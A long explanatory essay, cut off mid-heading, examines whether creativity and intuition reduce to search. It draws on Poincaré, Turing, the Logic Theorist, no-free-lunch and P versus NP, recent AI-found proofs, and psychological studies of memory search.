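# Is creativity just search? Chance, unconscious thought and the definition of machine intelligence

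## The claim that creativity is search, and the terms it needs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives psychology's standard definition of creativity as the production of things that are both new and valuable. Intuition is judgement that arrives without awareness of the steps behind it. For more than a century, some mathematicians, psychologists and computer scientists have held that both consist of trying a great many combinations, largely by chance and outside awareness, and keeping the few that work. Others hold that creative people have a capacity that no amount of trying combinations could replace. The dispute now extends to machines, because AI systems that work partly by trying things out have begun to prove new theorems, and any conclusion about human creativity seems to apply to them too.

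### Poincaré's two hypotheses

In his 1908 lecture *L'Invention Mathématique*, known in English as "Mathematical Creation", the French mathematician Henri Poincaré described how he discovered the Fuchsian functions. These functions repeat their values under a family of transformations, much as the sine function repeats under a shift. For fifteen days he had tried to prove that no such functions could exist, spending an hour or two each day trying many combinations without success. One evening he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and felt ideas collide until pairs of them locked together. By morning he had established that one class of the functions existed. Later, on a geological excursion, with his mathematics apparently forgotten, he was boarding an omnibus when he saw that the transformations he had used to define the functions were those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain at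 once, went on with a conversation, and checked the result when he got home. Two more ideas came in the same way, one on a walk above the sea and one in the street during his military service.

Poincaré inferred that long unconscious work lay behind these moments. He did not think it could work alone. The sudden ideas came only after days of deliberate effort that had seemed wasted, and conscious work had to follow, because the feeling of certainty was sometimes wrong. (Psychologists have since run experiments on incubation, the benefit of leaving a problem for a while.)

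Poincaré was most interested in how mathematicians choose among possible combinations. He observed that anyone can combine familiar mathematical objects, but nearly all the combinations will be worthless. The standard English version gives their number as infinite, while a French text of the lecture has "en nombre fini", finite in number. The difference matters a little, because someone could in principle check every item on a finite list. Nobody has time to check them all in either case, so something must pick out the good combinations, and Poincaré considered two accounts of what it is.

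On one account, the unconscious correctly guesses which combinations will be useful and forms only those. It would then be a better guesser than the conscious mind, since it succeeds where conscious effort has failed, and Poincaré confessed that he would hate to accept this. On the other account, the unconscious is an automaton that blindly forms great numbers of combinations. Almost all of them stay out of awareness, because only a combination that stirs the mathematician's sense of beauty becomes conscious. Poincaré argued that beautiful combinations tend to be useful, since a well-ordered whole lets the mind foresee a law. As evidence, he reported that when one of his sudden ideas turned out to be false, it was almost always one that would have been elegant had it been true.

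That is a good observation about the filter, but it is hardly evidence about the unconscious process behind it. A sense of beauty would let elegant mistakes through whether the unconscious had formed a thousand other combinations or none.

Poincaré saw a further difficulty in the automatic account. If the unconscious forms only a small part of the possible combinations, and forms them at random, a good one will hardly ever be among them. He answered by comparing ideas to the hooked atoms of the Greek philosopher Epicurus. Conscious effort unhooks certain ideas from the wall and sets them moving. They keep moving after the effort stops, colliding with each other and with ideas still at rest. The collisions are random, but the thinker had a reason for setting those particular ideas in motion, so every new combination contains at least one promising idea. By the end of the lecture, the automatic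 unconscious no longer draws on everything the mathematician knows. Poincaré called his views "very hypothetical", and they rest on one man's memories of events decades earlier.

### Turing and the Dartmouth proposal

Alan Turing gave the idea a more general form in 1948, having distinguished mathematical intuition from mechanical rule-following in 1939. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, he suggested that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search. He began with problems of the form "find a number n such that...". The crudest method is to test each whole number in order, which he expected to work only in the simplest cases. He proposed that thinking is a search by brains for combinations with particular properties. He also described two other searches: evolution, which searches for combinations of genes with survival as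 the criterion, and the cultural search that a human community carries out together. Poincaré had denied that any machine, however perfect, could do a mathematician's work, because people feel the rules of good choice and can hardly state them. Turing had a rather similar picture of thought but took it as a reason to try building such a machine.

Seven years later, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which gave the field its name, discussed the theory of calculation and creativity under separate headings. The section on calculation considered well-defined problems, meaning problems where a machine can test whether a proposed answer is valid. It noted that one can solve such a problem by trying all possible answers in order, but that this method is inefficient. The section on creativity offered a conjecture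 it called "fairly attractive and yet clearly incomplete": creative thinking differs from competent, unimaginative thinking by the injection of some randomness, which intuition must guide if it is to be efficient. The conjecture is incomplete because it relies on intuition for the hard part, guiding the randomness, without saying what intuition is.

In *On the stochastics of human and artificial creativity*, Sæbø and Brovold (2024) try to fill the gap by comparing a train of thought to the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method for drawing samples from a probability distribution. The algorithm repeatedly draws a random candidate, usually one that depends on the current value, and then accepts or rejects it according to a target distribution. In the simplest version, it always accepts a candidate that is more probable under the target than the current value, and it accepts a less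 probable one with a chance equal to the candidate's probability divided by the current value's. The random draw stands for the passing thought, and the target stands for the thinker's inherited or learned biases about what is useful. A person thinks inside the box as long as these biases stay fixed, and has to change them to think outside it. This is an admirably definite statement of what Poincaré and the Dartmouth group had in mind, but it remains an analogy, because showing that an algorithm could produce chains resembling thought is no evidence that brains run it.

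### The parts of a search

An anagram illustrates the terms. The six different letters G, H, I, K, N and T spell one common English word and can be arranged in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 ways. These 720 strings are the *search space*, the set of candidates in which the solver looks for a solution. The *generator* is whatever proposes the next string, and the *evaluator* is whatever decides whether to keep or discard it, in this case a dictionary check.

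*Random enumeration* means proposing candidates by chance or in a fixed order, without knowing which are likely to work. A solver who shuffles the 720 strings and tries each one in turn needs 360.5 attempts on average. One who draws at random and puts each string back needs 720. In *guided search*, knowledge or earlier results make the better candidates more likely to be proposed. For example, a solver who reads English may notice that many words end in -ght. Putting those three letters at the end leaves only K, N and I to arrange, so there are six strings to try and finding KNIGHT takes 3.5 attempts on average. The rule about -ght is a *heuristic*, which means that it usually guides the search well but doesn't guarantee a solution. If the letters were A, E, G, H, R and T, a solver who always followed the rule would never find GATHER.

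A search can be both random and guided. A solver who fixes -ght at the end and then shuffles K, N and I is searching at random within a region chosen using knowledge, roughly as Poincaré's atoms do. The search space also depends on how the solver sets up the problem. A person who goes through the six-letter words in a dictionary, checking whether each one's letters match, is solving the same anagram in a different space and with a different evaluator.

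The anagram is easy to evaluate because a dictionary settles the matter at once, but evaluation can be hard. The philosopher Margaret Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, pointed out that a computer can endlessly make novel combinations of stored ideas, and that the difficulty is in generating and pruning them so that many are interesting. One of her examples is JAPE, a program that composes punning riddles such as "What do you call a strange market? A bizarre bazaar." JAPE uses a network of more than 30,000 units, with links for meaning, sound, spelling, grammar and syllable count, and its programmers also had to write rules defining what counts as appropriate for each type of joke. Even to make feeble jokes, the program needs a good deal of knowledge about where to look, and Boden remarks that its method is very different from pulling random combinations out of the network.

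### Five claims

People who say that creativity is just search usually assert several things together:

1. Creative thought is search.
2. The generator in creative thought is random.
3. The creative work happens unconsciously.
4. Intuition is the same process as deliberate creative thought, only unobserved.
5. A machine that searches is therefore intelligent (or, as others conclude from the same premise, therefore is not).

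Any one of these claims could be true and the rest false. Suppose all creative thought resembled the work of a solver who writes out the six strings ending in -ght on paper, in alphabetical order. Creativity would then be search, with nothing random or unconscious about it. Intuition might still be something else, perhaps memory, and nothing would follow about machines. On a loose enough reading, the claim that creativity is search is true of everything, since even a person who sees KNIGHT at a glance could count as having searched through one candidate. To be informative, the claim must mean that the thinker forms several candidates, knowingly or not, and discards some of them. It would then be false if the unconscious worked like the discerning one Poincaré described, which forms only the good combinations.

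Randomness can also occur without search. A composer who throws dice for every note and keeps whatever comes up is using chance, but never weighs one candidate against another. The word "random" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that chance plays some part or that knowledge plays none. Washington University in St. Louis' *The Infinite Monkeys Aren’t Random Anymore* (2026) grants that an AI model which generates and prunes is similar in spirit to the proverbial monkeys at typewriters. But a true monkey tries all strings with equal probability, whereas a model trained on the mathematical literature favours likely mathematical continuations. Such a model may still pick among continuations by chance, with odds that its knowledge makes very unequal. Someone who calls the generator random ought to say which meaning they intend.

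Unconscious work need not be search either. Under Poincaré's hypothesis that the hidden self is discerning, it goes straight to the useful combination, with no rejected candidates and no role for chance. Poincaré also did not think that all mathematical work could be unconscious. He reported that unconscious work never gave him the result of a long calculation, only a point of departure for one.

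A clerk who has done the same multiplication often enough may know the answer by intuition, without being aware of any steps. If the clerk's brain still runs through those steps, this intuition is the deliberate process gone unobserved, and it involves neither search nor chance. In the Dartmouth conjecture, by contrast, creative thinking involves trying things out, and intuition guides the trying. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) makes the same distinction between intuition and search in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, which discusses an AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. He credits the find to a sort of intuition acquired through machine learning, combined with extensive computational search. This distinction poses a problem for the view that intuition is itself unobserved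 search, because something must guide that search too. If the guide is a further search, that search also needs a guide, and if it is not, then intuition contains something besides search.

The inference about machines is a separate question because it depends on what "intelligent" means. The mathematicians who examined one AI-found proof, on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, described a model that tried ideas from across mathematics, moved through them quickly, and worked methodically once it found the one that mattered. Washington University in St. Louis attributes the result entirely to the model's learned sense of what a real argument looks like. Aschieri's *MECHANICAL INTELLIGENCE AND CREATIVE INTELLIGENCE* describes the same pattern of work as brute force combined with an unrivalled breadth of knowledge, and calls it mechanical. The two largely agree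 on what the machine did, and more facts about its search would not resolve their disagreement. A person who judges intelligence by results could call such a machine intelligent while denying that human beings create by searching.

### What "reduce to" could mean

The claim that creativity reduces to search can be read in several ways. The strictest reading is that creativity is identical to search, as heat in a gas is the motion of its molecules. Every creative act would then be a search and nothing more, and one clear case of a new idea that came without any rejected candidates would refute the claim.

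The claim that search explains creativity is weaker than the claim that creativity is search, because search might explain a creative idea only together with other facts, such as facts about memory or training. Six attempts explain how the solver found KNIGHT only if we add that the solver knew about -ght, and the solver may not have learned this by searching. Some philosophers deny that any explanation is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Carl Hausman's view that earlier events cannot predict or explain a truly creative product, even in principle. Maria Kronfeldner replies that a thing can have causes and still be new, since even a predicted novelty adds something to the world that was not there before. She rules out only certain causes, such as copying and mechanical routine. Her reply seems right, since Hausman's standard would make every human invention a kind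 of miracle. That creators cannot say how they create does not show that creativity cannot be explained, just as physiologists can explain digestion although most people cannot.

The word "just" implies that once we explain creativity as search, there is nothing left to admire. An explanation doesn't justify that judgement. Boden calls creativity a marvel of the human mind and denies in the same paper that there is any magic in it, and a full account of a tennis champion's serve would not make it less impressive. Still, worth is not entirely separate from process. Several philosophers hold that a thing counts as creative only if the right sort of process made it. If someone admires an arrangement of stones on a beach as creative and then learns that wind and waves put them there, the stones are as pretty as before, but the word "creative" no longer fits. Similarly, most people would think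 less of a composer if they learned that a symphony came from random enumeration, but probably not if they learned that the composer had searched for it, guided at each step by a trained ear.

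## Random enumeration, random walks and guided search

No composer could write a symphony by random enumeration, because it would take too many tries. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and let E be the average number of tries a solver needs. The solver makes one try and, with probability 1 − p, is back at the start. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. If one candidate in a million works, the search takes a million tries on average. Not repeating failed candidates roughly halves that figure, as it did with the anagram, but still leaves about 500,000 tries.

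When a solution has many parts, p becomes tiny. A proof of 40 steps, with ten possible moves at each step, has 10⁴⁰ possible paths. If only one complete path works, a computer testing a billion paths every second would need 10³¹ seconds to test them all, more than 20 trillion times the age of the universe. If the solver knows enough to rule out eight of the ten moves at each step, 2⁴⁰ paths remain, about 1.1 × 10¹², and the same computer finishes in 18 minutes.

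The knowledge has to be very reliable, though. If the narrowing keeps the right move 95% of the time at each step, the probability that it keeps the right move at all 40 steps is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. The rest of the time, the solver searches the whole reduced space and finds nothing.

A solver can also save work by recognising progress. Suppose a mathematician can tell, after every ten steps, whether the result is a useful lemma, a proved statement that helps prove the theorem. The 40-step search then breaks into four ten-step searches. Even with all ten moves open at every step, that makes 4 × 10¹⁰ paths, or 40 seconds of computing. The generator does not need to improve, because all the saving comes from an evaluator that can assess unfinished work.

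### Cumulative selection

The biologist Richard Dawkins demonstrated this last point in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). He imagined a monkey trying to type a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, on a typewriter with only 26 letters and a space bar. The line has 28 characters, so there are 27²⁸ possible strings, about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰. By the 1/p rule, the monkey needs that many attempts on average.

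Dawkins then wrote a program that starts from a random string, makes many copies of it with occasional random errors, picks the copy that most resembles the target, and breeds the next generation from that one. In the run he printed, the program reached the target in generation 43. It took about half an hour in BASIC, a slow language, and 11 seconds when he rewrote it in Pascal.

A simplified version of the search shows why it needs far fewer tries than random typing. It starts with all 28 characters wrong. At each try, it puts a random character in a random position and undoes the change if it makes the string worse. When k characters are still wrong, a try picks one of them with probability k/28 and supplies the right character with probability 1/27, so it makes progress with probability k/756. The average wait for that improvement is 756/k tries. Adding up the waits for k from 28 down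 to 1 gives 756 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/28), which is about 2,970. The changes are as random as the monkey's typing, but undoing the harmful ones reduces the number of tries from 10⁴⁰ to about three thousand.

The search gets shorter only because the evaluator gives partial credit. If it returned only "right" or "wrong" for the whole string, as a password check does, the program would have nothing to build on. Partial credit also makes the demonstration a flawed model of discovery, because the program measures closeness to a sentence that Dawkins had already typed in. He pointed out himself that evolution has no distant target and selects only for short-term survival and reproduction. In *Climbing Mount Improbable* (1996), he turned to programs that breed artificial spider webs, where no one specifies the ideal web and the program scores each one by the flies it catches.

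The spider webs answer part of the objection by showing that a search can work without a destination set in advance. It still needs some measure that tends to rise along the way, and for many creative problems nobody knows of one. Half a proof may look promising and lead nowhere, and a wrong theory may fit the data better than an early version of the right one. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Dean Simonton built a theory of creativity on blind variation and selection, which also has to explain what does the selecting before the work is finished.

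### The Logic Theorist and the British Museum

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon faced enormous search spaces when they wrote the Logic Theorist, a program completed in 1956 to prove theorems in elementary logic. Newell had learned about heuristics as a Stanford undergraduate, in classes taught by the mathematician George Pólya. The National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997) describes heuristic as "the art of guided search" and credits those classes with showing Newell its role in creative thinking.

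One way to prove such theorems without heuristics is to start with the axioms, apply every rule of inference in every permitted way to get all the one-step proofs, do the same to those results to get all the two-step proofs, and continue until the theorem appears. Newell, Shaw and Simon nicknamed this the British Museum algorithm, after the monkeys who would eventually type out all the books in the museum's library. It involves no chance, but it still counts as random enumeration because the theorem being proved has no effect on the order in which proofs are generated. Given unlimited time, it finds any proof that exists. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) estimated that their main exhaustive procedure would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes.

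The Logic Theorist works backward from the theorem it has to prove. If the theorem is B and the program's memory contains "A implies B", it tries to prove A. If the theorem is "A implies C" and the memory contains "A implies B", it tries to prove "B implies C". It also looks for a stored theorem that it can turn into the desired one by substituting new expressions for the variables. It attempts a substitution only if the two formulas match on simple features, such as the number of distinct variables, which limits the attempts to about a tenth of the theorems in memory.

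Its proof of "p implies p" is an example of these methods. The program first looked for a theorem similar enough for a substitution and found none. It then worked backward by another method and was left having to prove p itself, which is impossible because p can be any statement, true or false. Next it found the stored theorem "p implies (p or p)". It then only had to prove "(p or p) implies p", which is an axiom. So the program used trial and error, but it tried only a handful of candidates, all of which had some connection with the goal.

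*Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) treats the program's runs as data on problem solving. Newell and colleagues gave it the first 52 theorems of chapter 2 of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* in order and let it use each theorem it had proved. It proved 38 of them, about half in under a minute each. It proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with the earlier theorems in memory, failed with only the axioms, and took 15 minutes with the axioms and one helpful theorem. The earlier theorems acted as the stepping stones in the arithmetic above. But having more theorems could also slow the program down. Theorem 2.48 took about 45 minutes with all the earlier theorems, because the program explored so many blind alleys, and about 15 minutes with only the axioms and one earlier theorem.

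Newell and colleagues took this as evidence about people too. They argued that a program that finds proofs strongly supports the theory behind it, since no rival theory was detailed enough to find any. They also noted that people, like the program, do better with hints and with problems in a helpful order. These are fair points, but they had no detailed human data to compare with the program's runs, and they said that they had designed it to prove theorems and had not fitted it to human behaviour. The Logic Theorist shows that guided search can do some work that people had thought mysterious. It also shows that such a search can work without chance, because the program, as they describe it, chooses its next step without any random draw.

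Newell and colleagues are more persuasive on insight. Psychologists had long argued over whether people solve problems by trial and error or by grasping a problem's structure. Newell's group replied that a solver who grasps the structure still searches, but in a smaller space or in a better order. How much trial and error an observer sees in the Logic Theorist depends on how much of its record the computer prints.

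### No free lunch

It is tempting to look for a search method so good that it needs no knowledge of the problem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that there is none. Fix a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores, and let a problem f be any assignment of scores to candidates. Let d be the sequence of scores that an algorithm has seen after testing m different candidates. Then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂ that never test the same candidate twice,

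Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where each sum runs over every possible problem f. In words, if all problems are equally likely, every algorithm has the same chance of seeing any given run of scores.

An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box may or may not contain a prize, which makes eight possible arrangements. Whichever box a player opens first, it holds a prize in four of the eight. In two more, the player finds the first prize in the second box opened, in one it is in the third, and in one there is no prize at all. Using the contents of the first box to choose the second doesn't help, because across all eight arrangements those contents give no information about the other boxes. If the first box is empty, the second is full in two of the four remaining arrangements, whichever box the player picks.

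An algorithm that beats blind enumeration on some problems must do worse on others, and its success depends on how well its assumptions fit the problem. Dawkins's program relies on the assumption that a string similar to a good string is likely to be good too. If every string had an unrelated random score, breeding from the best copy would be no better than typing at random.

The theorem averages over all problems with equal weight, and nearly all of them are patternless, meaning that no description of the scores is much shorter than the full table. The problems people care about come from a world with regularities, so a solver can benefit from quite general knowledge, such as that nearby places have similar weather or that a proof often resembles the proofs of similar theorems, without knowing anything in advance about the case at hand. The theorem therefore does not support the conclusions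 people sometimes draw from it, that general intelligence is impossible or that a good searcher must already know the answer. It also counts only how many candidates an algorithm tests, not how long the algorithm takes to choose them.

A guide to search works if its assumptions fit the world, and those assumptions need not come from another guided search. This helps with the regress that arises if intuition guides search but is itself a search that needs a guide. Evolution, for example, could start with blind variation because small changes to an organism often have small effects.

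### Peirce's argument from successful guesses

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had made a related point about scientists. He used the word abduction for proposing a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact. In his Harvard lectures of 1903, he imagined a physicist who meets a new phenomenon. Any number of things might have caused it, including the positions of the planets or a magic word that the dowager empress of China spoke a year ago. Only one of the trillions of trillions of possible hypotheses is true, but physicists come close to it after a dozen guesses at most. Peirce thought that by chance they would probably not have done so in all the time since the earth became solid.

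With 10²⁴ hypotheses, a dozen random guesses would include the true one with probability 1.2 × 10⁻²³. If scientists succeed within a dozen guesses, they are not giving every hypothesis they could have thought of an equal chance. Peirce concluded that the human mind has a natural affinity with the truth about nature, a kind of instinct for guessing. He compared it to the instinct of a newly hatched chick, which pecks at food without first working through every possible theory of what to do.

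Peirce's argument works well against random enumeration but is much weaker evidence for a special faculty. Anything that narrows the range of hypotheses would produce the same success, and a trained physicist has many ways to narrow it. The physicist ignores the empress's words because centuries of experience suggest that distant speech does not affect laboratory equipment. Peirce's estimate of a dozen guesses is also generous to scientists, since historians celebrate the guesses that worked. For much of the eighteenth century, chemists wrongly held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston.

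The usual reply to Peirce is evolutionary, and he anticipated part of it. Animals whose expectations about falling objects, food or other animals were badly wrong left fewer descendants, so the survivors' guesses about such things are better than chance. Peirce traced the beginnings of physics to the instincts for getting food, and the beginnings of psychology to those for dealing with mates and other people. But natural selection can hardly have made anyone good at guessing about Fuchsian functions, which helped none of our ancestors survive. Learning better explains good guesses about subjects so remote from ordinary life, because each generation starts from inherited theories that have already survived criticism.

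### What would follow if P equalled NP

Complexity theory, the study of how much work computational problems require, can be used to ask more exactly whether finding good ideas must be harder than recognising them. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku, which may take a long time to solve but only seconds to check. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody has proved whether every problem in NP is also in P, which would mean that P = NP, but most computer scientists believe that the two classes are different.

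Mathematical proof fits this pattern. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols in a given formal system is a problem in NP, since a computer can check a proof line by line. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel wrote that if a machine could answer such questions in a number of steps proportional to n or n², it could replace the mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms.

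The mathematician Avi Wigderson extended this idea beyond mathematics in *Knowledge, Creativity and P versus NP* (2009). He argued that a scientist looking for a theory that fits the data, or an engineer looking for a design that meets the specification, would recognise the answer if they saw it. If P equalled NP, and the algorithm were fast enough, a machine could find such answers about as easily as people check them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in a 2006 blog post, *Reasons to Believe*, that in that case creative leaps would have no special value, and anyone who could appreciate a symphony would be a Mozart.

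To get from recognising good work to finding it, someone must write the evaluator as a fast program. A proof checker is such a program, but nobody has one for symphonies, and appreciating Mozart may depend on a lifetime of listening that no one can state as a rule. A programmer might train a neural network to predict which music people admire and then search for the piece with the highest predicted score. That search might well return noise that is rated highly only because of some quirk in the network. A polynomial-time algorithm can also be slow. One that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps would need 10¹⁰⁰ steps for an input of length ten. Basu and Sabin similarly point out that a proof that P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice.

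A proof that P differs from NP would not show that human creativity is beyond machines. It would mean that no algorithm solves every instance of certain problems in polynomial time. Mathematicians solve only the instances that the methods they know can handle, and a machine could do the same.

The standard NP problem 3SAT is to decide whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Enumeration means trying up to 2ⁿ settings. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3SAT needs exponentially many steps in n. In October 2026, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm whose running time scales roughly like exp(n/√log n). That is faster than experts had thought possible, but √log n is only about 2.6 when n is 1,000, and the running time still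 grows faster than any polynomial.

Evidence on the other side came on 23 November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP differs from VNP. This is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, about formulas built from addition and multiplication. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97% to 95%, and that the new proofs raised it to 96%. The next day, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) added that he now felt a proof was "not far". If he is right, finding a solution is harder in general than checking one, and solvers of every kind will have to keep exploiting whatever structure their problems have.

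### Whether chance does any creative work

Chance itself plays little part in any of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argued in his essay *Lawful Creativity* (2008) that people mistake creativity for disorder because creative ideas are surprising. A million-to-one quantum event is also surprising, and reporting it takes about 20 bits, the same as reporting 20 coin flips, but nobody would call it creative. On his account, a creative surprise is an idea that ranks high in a person's preferences but low in their search order. An engineer who had known only horse-drawn vehicles would have put "set fire to fuel inside the vehicle" near the bottom of any list of designs. The internal combustion engine is a creative surprise because the vehicle moves. An explosion would not have surprised the engineer, who already knew what fire does.

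It follows that creativity can break any rule except the criterion for what counts as a solution. Without some criterion, there is no reason to prefer one change to another, or to make any change at all. Yudkowsky applied this even to art that claims to have no rules. He argued that a heap of rubbish in a gallery still has to impress critics, and that a conventional landscape would fail that test. This is a little unfair to modern art, much of which pleases people who have never read any criticism, but the argument doesn't depend on the example.

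His definition makes creativity depend on the observer. The same engine surprises an engineer who thinks of horses first but seems obvious to one who thinks of fuel first. So the definition explains more about why an idea seems creative than about how someone came up with it.

Chance often helps a search in practice. A random jump can free a search that has got stuck, and for some problems the simplest fast algorithms make random choices. But the benefit usually comes from variety, which a fixed procedure can often supply too. Computers generally use pseudo-random numbers, which a deterministic formula generates, and the search works just as well. Aaronson describes a recent case in which randomness turned out to be unnecessary. Computer scientists had long had a randomised algorithm that finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network, in time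 proportional to the network's size. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one that does the same without randomness, and they credited its main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

### How people search their memories

Psychologists have tested whether people's own searches look random, mostly by asking them to name as many animals as possible in a few minutes and recording the order and timing of the answers. *Probabilistic modeling of the semantic fluency task with extended Markov networks* explains that people tend to start with typical, familiar words and words they learned early in life. According to *Leveraging relatedness‐based measures in people with language disorders*, they also answer in clusters, perhaps several farm animals followed by several insects, without being asked to.

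Thomas Hills, Michael Jones and Peter Todd proposed in *Optimal Foraging in Semantic Memory* (2012) that people search memory as animals search for food. *Evidence for optimal semantic search throughout adulthood* illustrates the idea with berries. The more berries a forager has picked from a bush, the longer the next one takes to find, but walking to another bush also takes time. Ecologists have worked out that the best policy is to leave a bush when the picking rate there falls to the average rate for the whole area, including travel time. This result is called the marginal value theorem.

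Hills and colleagues asked 141 people to name animals for three minutes. They used a computer model trained on a large body of text to measure how similar the animals were in meaning, and treated clusters of related animals as the bushes. People took longer to name the first animal in a new cluster than the second. They tended to leave a cluster when their rate of recall dropped to about their long-run average, as the theorem prescribes, and those who followed this policy more closely named more animals. A model that switched between local search, based on similarity to the last animal, and global search, based on how common each animal's name is, fitted the answers better than models that never switched. This looks like a guided search in which people decide when to move on.

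Joshua Abbott, Joseph Austerweil and Thomas Griffiths showed in *Random Walks on Semantic Networks Can Resemble Optimal Foraging* (2015) that the pattern can arise without any such decision. They built a network of word associations from a survey in which people gave the first word that came to mind in response to each of about 5,000 words. Their simulated searcher started at "animal", moved along the links at random, and named each animal the first time it landed on one. It had no rule for leaving a cluster, but its answers still came in clusters, with longer gaps between them, and it left each cluster at about the time the theorem prescribes. A searcher among the farm animals tends to stay there because most of the links lead to other farm animals, and it produces fewer new names as it keeps returning to ones it has already given.

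Such a walk is random only in the sense that chance plays a part in it. Suppose a person knows 40,000 words, each with 20 equally strong links, and the word they need is two links from the cue by a single route. Finding it by drawing words at random from the whole vocabulary takes 40,000 draws on average. A two-step walk from the cue reaches it with probability 1/20 × 1/20, so finding it takes 400 such walks on average, or 800 steps. Rewiring the links at random would remove this advantage, even though the walker would still follow the same rule. The links hold what the person has learned about which things go together, so a random walk through memory is a guided search even though each step is chosen without reference to the target. Poincaré's image of colliding atoms was an attempt to describe something like this.

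Jones, Hills and Todd objected in a reply the same year that the network already contained part of the answer. People search their memories when they give the first word that comes to mind, so a network made from their responses may contain traces of the search process it is supposed to replace. The objection is serious, but Aida Nematzadeh, Filip Miscevic and Suzanne Stevenson answered part of it in *Simple Search Algorithms on Semantic Networks Learned from Language Use* (2016). They built their networks from ordinary language instead of association tests, and a plain random walk again reproduced the human pattern. The network's structure can therefore come from a source other than memory search, though this doesn't show that people's searches lack direction.

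Some later evidence suggests that people do exercise control. *Executive functioning moderates the decline of retrieval fluency in time* supports Abbott and colleagues' claim that the typicality and similarity of the animals explain much of the variation in people's recall. But the strength of these effects also depended on how well each person could hold back irrelevant responses. The paper suggests that such control can partly make up for the slowdown as the easy answers run out, which an undirected walk would not do.

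Naming animals takes little creativity, so other researchers have used the Remote Associates Test, a common laboratory measure of creative problem solving. It gives three words, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", and asks for a fourth that goes with all of them, here "cheese". In *Multiply-constrained semantic search in the Remote Associates Test* (2013), Kevin Smith, David Huber and Edward Vul asked people to report every guess as it came to mind, then compared the guesses using a statistical measure of how closely words are related. Most guesses related mainly to one of the three words at a time. Each guess also tended to resemble the previous one more than their shared cue would explain. Random enumeration would produce neither pattern. People also don't seem to combine all three clues at once and go straight to the answer, though having to report guesses may encourage them to produce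 more.

In *Empirical Evidence for Markov Chain Monte Carlo in Memory Search* (2014), David Bourgin and colleagues ran search models closely resembling the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm on a semantic network and compared the models' guesses with people's guesses on this test. The models reproduced much of the human pattern, including the clusters and the dependence of each guess on the last. This gives Sæbø and Brovold's analogy between that algorithm and a train of thought some of the evidence it lacked, at least for word puzzles. Other procedures might fit the same guesses equally well.

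If structure matters this much, creative people may differ from others partly in how their memories are organised. Yoed Kenett and Joseph Austerweil explored this in *Examining Search Processes in Low and High Creative Individuals with Random Walks* (2016), using two networks that earlier research had built from the word associations of people with low and high scores on creativity tests. The networks had the same number of words and links, so only the arrangement differed. Random walks on the high-creativity network reached a larger number of different words and travelled further from their starting point in the same number of steps.

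The random process was the same for both groups, and the better-connected memory still gave a wider range of ideas. But the walks were simulated and did not have to produce anything useful. The networks also came from free association, so the objection of Jones, Hills and Todd applies again. The more creative group may have had similar memories to the other group and searched them differently. Marcela Ovando-Tellez and colleagues found signs that both memory structure and search matter in *An investigation of the cognitive and neural correlates of semantic memory search related to creative ability* (2022). They asked people for associations to words with several meanings and counted how often each person switched from one meaning to another. People who switched more were better at combining remote associates, and switching was correlated with both the structure of their semantic memory and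 their capacity for mental control.

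## The theory that ideas arise by blind variation and selection

Donald Campbell's theory offers an answer to a puzzle about learning that Plato raised in his dialogue *Meno*. A person who already knows which idea will work has nothing to discover, and a person who doesn't know can't pick it out in advance. In *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960), Campbell argued that people get past this difficulty by trying ideas without knowing which will succeed and keeping those that do.

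The thinker produces a series of ideas, which Campbell called thought trials, and checks each one against some criterion, usually in the head but sometimes by experiment. The thinker discards ideas that fail, remembers one that passes, and can use it as knowledge in later problems. So the process needs a generator, an evaluator that applies a consistent standard, and a memory.

Campbell knew that people seldom start from nothing, but he argued that whatever guides them is itself knowledge that someone must have gained through earlier blind trials. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, an essay that follows Campbell, likewise argues that when people face practical problems, their expectations about what will work come from remembered successes and failures.

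This may well be true of knowledge as a whole, but it makes the theory hard to test on any particular idea. If a chemist goes straight to the right compound, a supporter can say that the blind trials happened years earlier, in the chemist's training or in other chemists' work.

### "Blind" does not mean random

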